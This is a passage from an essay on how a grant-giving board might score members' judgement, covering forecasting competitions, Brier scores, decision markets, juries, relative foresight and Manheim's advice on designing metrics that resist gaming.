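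Suppose Alice thinks a project has an 80 per cent chance of success, and she knows Bob will say 90. If she reports 80 per cent, she beats him only if the project fails. If she reports 91 per cent, she beats him whenever it succeeds. Reporting 91 makes her expected Brier penalty slightly worse but raises her chance of winning, by her own estimate, from 20 to 80 per cent. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model forecasters who care about beating one another as well as about their scores, and find that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one.

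Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games. He modelled each team's chance of winning and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Planning around his competitors took effort that he could have spent on predicting the games.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. A forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, but a fixed rule has only finitely many possible results, so some changes to a forecast don't affect who wins.

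Their solution is a lottery in which better scores give forecasters a better chance of winning. With two forecasters and one event, each starts with a 50 per cent chance of the prize and gains or loses half the difference between their Brier scores. In the example, Alice expects a 50.5 per cent chance if she reports 80 per cent and a 49.9 per cent chance if she reports 91, so she does better by being honest. But the better forecaster now wins only slightly more than half the time. For many independent events, they hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most, which reliably selects the better forecaster if there are enough events.

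This lottery may need many events. According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the number it needs to find the best of n forecasters grows roughly as n log n, whereas an ordinary contest among honest forecasters needs only about log n. A later method needs about as few events as the ordinary contest, but it also adds randomness and makes forecasters only approximately honest. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either method.

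WOMAC, a proposed scoring method, aims to reduce the role of luck. If an event with a 5 per cent chance happens, a forecaster who said 6 per cent gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88. Under WOMAC, the organiser works out which combination of the other forecasters' predictions best fits the results, and scores each person by their squared distance from that combined estimate. If the estimate is 4 per cent, the forecaster's penalty is only 0.0004. On real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted people's later performance better than the usual scores did.

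A forecaster could exploit this by predicting what the best colleagues will say. Srinivasan and colleagues admit that the method's incentives are hard to analyse directly. Their theory also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. That assumption fails when most of a board underrates applicants without degrees, and a member who sees those applicants' promise will then look like a poor forecaster.

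The problem may be milder on a small board. According to Srinivasan and colleagues' summary, *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that ordinary contests can sometimes still identify good forecasters and keep them roughly honest, but only when there are few skilled experts.

A foundation could skip the single prize and score each member by the average of the other members' Brier penalties minus the member's own. Witkowski and colleagues trace this idea to a 2004 paper by Kilgour and Gerchak. Alice can't change Bob's penalty by changing her own forecast, so she should still report what she believes. The subtraction also adjusts for difficult cases. But voting weight would have to rise in a straight line with this score. A bonus for passing some mark would bring back the gambling, because a member just below the mark late in the year could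 earn the bonus if a bold forecast succeeded and would lose little if it failed.

### When the forecast decides what happens

A forecast about a grant is also harder to check than a weather forecast, because the foundation can check it only after funding the project, and the forecast influences the decision to fund it.

Suppose the foundation funds projects with a forecast above 30 per cent and gives Brier penalties only for those it funds. If Alice's forecast decides whether a project is funded and she thinks it has a 35 per cent chance of success, she expects a penalty of 0.23 if she reports 35 per cent and none if she reports 29. She therefore has a reason to get a good project rejected. If the foundation instead awards one point minus the penalty for each project it funds, she gains by getting weak projects funded. When she thinks a project has a 25 per cent chance, she can expect 0.81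 points if she reports 31 per cent and none if she reports 25.

The problem is worse when several people forecast in turn. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two candidates has the better predicted chance of doing well. Suppose, to add some illustrative numbers, that the current forecasts are 80 per cent for B and 50 per cent for A, and an expert thinks B's is correct but A's should be 70. If the expert corrects A's forecast honestly, the manager hires B and the correction earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's forecast down to 60, the manager hires the weaker candidate, the expert gets paid for improving A's forecast, and nobody learns that B's was wrong.

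Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the highest predicted chance of success, no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for each forecaster in turn. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues work out when experts do have an incentive to reveal their beliefs about every option. The usual solution, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), is to choose partly at random, so that every option has at least a small chance of being chosen.

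The foundation could do this by giving each application below the threshold a 5 per cent chance of a grant and multiplying the forecaster's Brier penalty by 20 if it funds one. The forecaster's expected penalty is then 0.05 × 20 = 1 times the ordinary one, so they gain nothing by getting a project rejected. The foundation would similarly divide the penalty for any other project by its chance of being funded.

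This protects honesty, but it wastes money and makes the scores very noisy. If the foundation would otherwise reject 200 applications a year, it will fund about ten that it expects to be a waste of money. Those grants would also show how rejected projects turn out, which helps with the problem of missing outcomes. Someone who honestly gives a weak project a 10 per cent chance usually gets no penalty, because the foundation doesn't fund it, but there is one chance in 200 that it gets a grant and succeeds. The penalty is then 20 × 0.81 = 16.2, which is as much as the average total for 180 ordinary forecasts of 10 per cent. A smaller chance of funding would save money but make the noise worse. The foundation must also go through with the random grants, however embarrassing, or members will learn that their forecasts for weak projects don't count.

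*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) offers a way to avoid random choices. Experts forecast a proxy for a decision's consequences, one that the organisation will observe whatever it decides. A foundation might ask members to predict how an outside panel will rate each application. A member's score then doesn't depend on the foundation's decision, but Goodhart's law applies again, because the panel's rating is only a proxy for success and members would learn to predict what impresses panels.

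Small lenders have the same difficulty when they ask people in a community who will repay. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) points out that the usual scoring rules assume people's reports don't affect whether the outcome becomes known. In lending, the reports determine who gets a loan, and therefore whose repayment can be observed. The paper therefore combines scoring rules with ideas from auction theory.

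### Counting money instead of votes

Brier scores still don't account for the stakes. A bad forecast about a grant worth 20,000 hurts a member's score as much as an equally bad one about a grant worth 150. One remedy is to credit each member who votes for a project with its eventual worth minus its cost, and to count a rejected project as zero.

This scoring method finally gives David the credit he deserves. He can expect a total of 10,000 for supporting the hundred speculative projects described earlier, while Charlie can expect 3,500 for the hundred safe ones. A member who wants the highest expected total should vote yes exactly when a project's expected value is positive. Members also gain nothing by avoiding a vote on a good project.

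But large, rare successes make luck much more important. Even with a hundred projects each, David ends up behind Charlie about 13 per cent of the time. A single success makes up for 19 failures, so someone who backed one famous project by accident could stay at the top of the board for years.

Members would also have a strong reason to argue about what a success was worth. A bank can look at what the borrower repaid, but a foundation has to put a value on a healthier village or a new theory, often by relying on reports from the people who received the money. Friedman and Zeckhauser think there is no objective way to value outcomes in foreign policy. Jimmy Carter failed to rescue the American hostages in Iran but helped Egypt and Israel reach the Camp David Accords, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. They therefore give every decision equal weight when they score leaders,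 although they acknowledge that some matter much more than others.

The first critic of histocracy thought Market-Based Management was far more promising but didn't explain why. This is the American businessman Charles Koch's name for how he ran his company, Koch Industries. Managers give employees more authority over decisions as they show they can use it well, and pay them according to the value they create for the firm. This would suit David better than a hit rate would, but it depends heavily on managers' opinions of who created what, particularly when a project involves many people or takes years to produce results. An employee could gain by joining projects that were already going well, or by impressing the manager who divides up the credit. Koch succeeded with the method, but that doesn't show how much the way he allocated decisions contributed.

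### Betting on the answer

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, for example $1, if an event happens. If the price is 30 cents, traders collectively think the event has about a 30 per cent chance. Anyone who knows better can profit by trading, and people who are often wrong lose money and, with it, influence. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system of government called futarchy that uses such markets. Voters would decide how to measure national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if market prices implied that it would raise that measure.

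HonoreDB argued that histocracy would work in small groups, whereas markets need many participants. A critic replied that a market with an automated market maker needs only one. In Hanson's design, the sponsor sets an opening probability and anyone may change it. Each person receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. With Brier scores, someone who correctly moves a forecast from 50 to 70 per cent has an expected gain of 0.2², or 0.04 points. If the market opens at 50 per cent, the sponsor can lose at most 0.25 points in total, which is $250 for each application at $1,000 a point.

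This design also avoids rewarding people for easy cases. If the market probability is already 95 per cent, Charlie earns nothing by agreeing. To make money, he has to know something that earlier traders didn't.

HonoreDB also thought that markets make systematic mistakes. If a contract on an unlikely candidate is overpriced, betting against it might mean putting up $1,000 in January for a 99 per cent chance of $1,030 in November. The expected gain is only about 2 per cent, so few people would bother, and the price stays too high. The problem is worse for very rare events. HonoreDB imagined a government that wants to build a new kind of nuclear reactor in the middle of Cardiff if the risk of a meltdown within ten years is below one in 100,000. Nobody would tie up a dollar for ten years to earn a thousandth of a cent, so the government couldn't use the market to find out whether the risk was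 low enough.

One opponent answered that a country which really governed by markets would develop more complicated contracts to solve this. The opponent also argued that if somebody found a formula that beat the market, people would trade on it and prices would come to reflect it. HonoreDB replied that a histocracy could use the market's information in a similar way, by giving weight to a member who copied its prices. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to large, open markets. A foundation that wants to keep its applications confidential can't let strangers bet on them, and its twelve members might rarely trade.

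They also disagreed about foolish traders. HonoreDB assumed that a market roughly averages everyone's opinion and would be more accurate without the bets of someone who is always wrong. The opponent pointed out that such a person's money attracts better-informed traders, so additional foolish bets can make prices more accurate. This works only if there are enough informed traders with money to spare.

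Histocracy's critics listed several ways to manipulate it that a market would mostly avoid, such as earning voting weight on easy decisions and disputing verdicts. But when a decision is based on a market price, traders with an interest in the decision may try to move the price. For example, an applicant's friend might gladly lose $200 in the market to help the applicant win a $50,000 grant. Chen, Gao and colleagues study this kind of manipulation in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* and find that it stops the market from combining people's information under some conditions but not others.

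If the foundation funds whatever the market favours and cancels trades on the rest, traders will have the same reason as the expert in the hiring example to push down good options. A conditional price can also mislead the foundation even when traders are honest. Suppose an application has an even chance of success on what traders know now, but they expect the foundation to inspect the applicant's accounts and fund the project only if it finds no problems. The price of a contract on success *if the foundation funds it* might then be 80 cents. If the foundation sees this price and approves the grant without the inspection, the chance is still only 50 per cent. The foundation can reduce this bias by letting the inspectors trade and announcing exactly when it will decide.

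### Asking a jury

All these schemes rely on outcomes, which are noisy and often missing. People could instead judge the decision itself, perhaps through the independent jury suggested in the histocracy thread.

A jury that doesn't know what happened could estimate the chance of success that a careful reader should have given the application, as well as judge whether the board was right. The foundation could then score members by how close they came to the jury's estimate. If five jurors make independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A single outcome is a far noisier estimate of the probability, with a standard deviation of 30 points for a project with a 10 per cent chance of success and 50 points for one with an even chance.

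Jurors' errors won't be independent if they share a prejudice or read the same misleading summary. Whoever prepares the file can influence the verdict by leaving things out, and members would learn to vote for applications that read well. Jurors who never answer for their verdicts may also be careless. The foundation could check a sample of their estimates against outcomes, but it would need many cases to learn much.

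A commenter in the thread mentioned peer prediction, which covers methods that reward people according to how their reports compare with other people's, so that nobody needs to know the right answer. Under a simple version, jurors could agree perfectly by all saying "50 per cent" about everything. More sophisticated versions are designed to remove the incentive for such agreements, but a foundation would have to explain to its jurors why the formula does this.

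### Reviewing how members decided

A foundation could also review how carefully members reached their decisions, such as whether they considered alternatives and listened to objections. This protects a member who made a sensible choice but had bad luck. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, though, people judged on their process were less accurate than people judged on their results.

Friedman and Zeckhauser doubt that good procedure reliably leads to good foreign policy. In 1973 the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat decided to attack Israel although most of his advisers thought the plan would fail. He was known for trusting his instincts, so reviewers judging his process would probably have marked him down, but the war helped bring Israel to negotiate. Friedman and Zeckhauser also cite an experiment in which a well-known technique for analysing intelligence may have made estimates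 slightly less accurate. One success doesn't prove that Sadat's instincts were good, but these examples show that a foundation should test a checklist before rewarding people for following it.

A process is also easy to imitate. A member can write down three alternatives after already choosing a fourth, or invite an objection and ignore it. As a review relies more on paperwork, it increasingly measures how well members document their decisions.

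### Who saw it coming?

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose measuring *relative foresight*, which is a decision-maker's ability to anticipate the consequences of their choices, compared with other people who had similar information. The Harvard Kennedy School issued their paper as a draft in May 2024.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's main example is the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. Before the raid, officials gave President Barack Obama estimates of the chance that bin Laden was living in the suspected compound. Friedman and Zeckhauser use five of them: 40, 60, 70, 80 and 95 per cent. Obama said the chance was fifty-fifty. Since bin Laden was there, they count the raid against Obama's foresight, even though it is widely regarded as one of his successes. They give him credit for the failed surge of troops into Afghanistan, even though he approved it, because he had been more doubtful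 about it than his military advisers.

A person's result on each decision is the difference between their Brier score and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Obama's Brier score on the raid was 0.25, the group's average was 0.15 and the standard deviation was 0.14, so he did 0.74 standard deviations worse than average. A person's overall score is the average of these results over many decisions.

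A single outcome is weak evidence of which estimate was better. If we first thought 50 and 70 per cent equally likely to be the better reading of the evidence, finding bin Laden should raise our confidence in the higher figure only from 50 to 58 per cent (0.7/1.2). Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that the method needs many decisions. They also acknowledge that Obama may have said "fifty-fifty" to protect himself if the raid failed, and that leaders seldom state numbers. Because each leader is compared with a different group of advisers, the method can't show which of two leaders from different periods was better.

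For a board like the H Foundation's, this last limitation hardly matters, because Alice and Bob see the same applications. Relative foresight also deals with difficult cases and separates forecasting skill from boldness. But it measures only forecasting skill, so a member could score well and still have poor judgement about what is worth funding.

The formula creates an incentive to misreport, which Friedman and Zeckhauser didn't need to worry about because they were assessing past leaders who didn't know about the formula. Suppose someone in Obama's position believes the chance is 50 per cent, knows the other five estimates and wants the best expected score. Reporting 50 per cent gives an expected score 0.03 standard deviations above average, while reporting 70 per cent, which is close to the others' estimates, gives 0.17. The formula divides by the spread of the colleagues' penalties, which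 would be much wider if bin Laden were absent than if he were there, so it shrinks the reward for having doubted correctly. A foundation should therefore subtract the colleagues' average and skip the division, although this gives more weight to cases on which people disagree.

### Manheim's advice on building metrics

David Manheim, who helped to classify the ways in which proxies fail, recommends what he calls pre-gaming, in which the designers of a measure imagine how people will cheat before they introduce it. The H Foundation's members could spend an afternoon supposing that five years have passed and the person with the most voting weight is the worst judge on the board. They would probably think of easy applications and friendly verdicts as explanations within minutes. Manheim warns against responding with a rule for every trick. If a school measures classroom hours, teachers may spend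 less time preparing lessons, but a rule that also fixes their preparation time prevents them from using their own judgement.

Several of Manheim's other suggestions make a measure harder to predict. An organisation can keep it secret, choose parts of it after people have acted, or set some of the weights at random. The foundation could, for example, draw 20 applications at random at the end of the year for a jury to examine closely. Members couldn't know in advance which ones to be careful about, but they could still favour easy applications, because the sample would then be easy too. He notes that people gradually work out a secret measure from who gets rewarded, and that choosing the details afterwards can look unfair or let the people who choose them favour their friends.

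Using several measures makes it harder to score well by neglecting everything else. A board could combine Brier scores with colleagues' opinions of how much each member helps them. This fails if people can cheat on all the measures in the same way. Manheim says that testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they are copying the answers. Asking for colleagues' opinions also encourages flattery and revenge, especially when one member's gain is another's loss.

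Manheim also suggests setting a standard instead of rewarding the highest score. The foundation might give an equal vote to everyone whose forecasts are reasonably accurate. Members well above the standard would then gain little by improving their scores dishonestly, but members near it could gain a great deal. A limit can also become a target, and Manheim cites the maximum hours that airline crews may work, which airlines came to treat as the number they should work.

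The most cautious option is to use the records only for diagnosis. The foundation could show Bob that he overestimates new technology, or ask Alice to help him, without changing anybody's voting power. This removes the direct reward for a good record but gives up the main purpose of histocracy. The restriction may not last, either. In Britain, a phonics test designed to find children at risk of reading problems soon became a way to judge schools and teachers. Once the foundation has a list of who was right most often, somebody will want to use it to choose the next chair.

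Manheim bases this advice on examples and general reasoning, without an experiment comparing the methods. He also thinks organisations should sometimes abandon measurement, particularly when they can't agree on what they want. If half the H Foundation's board wants reliable local services and the other half wants scientific breakthroughs, no score will identify the members with the best judgement, because the two halves disagree about what good judgement should achieve.
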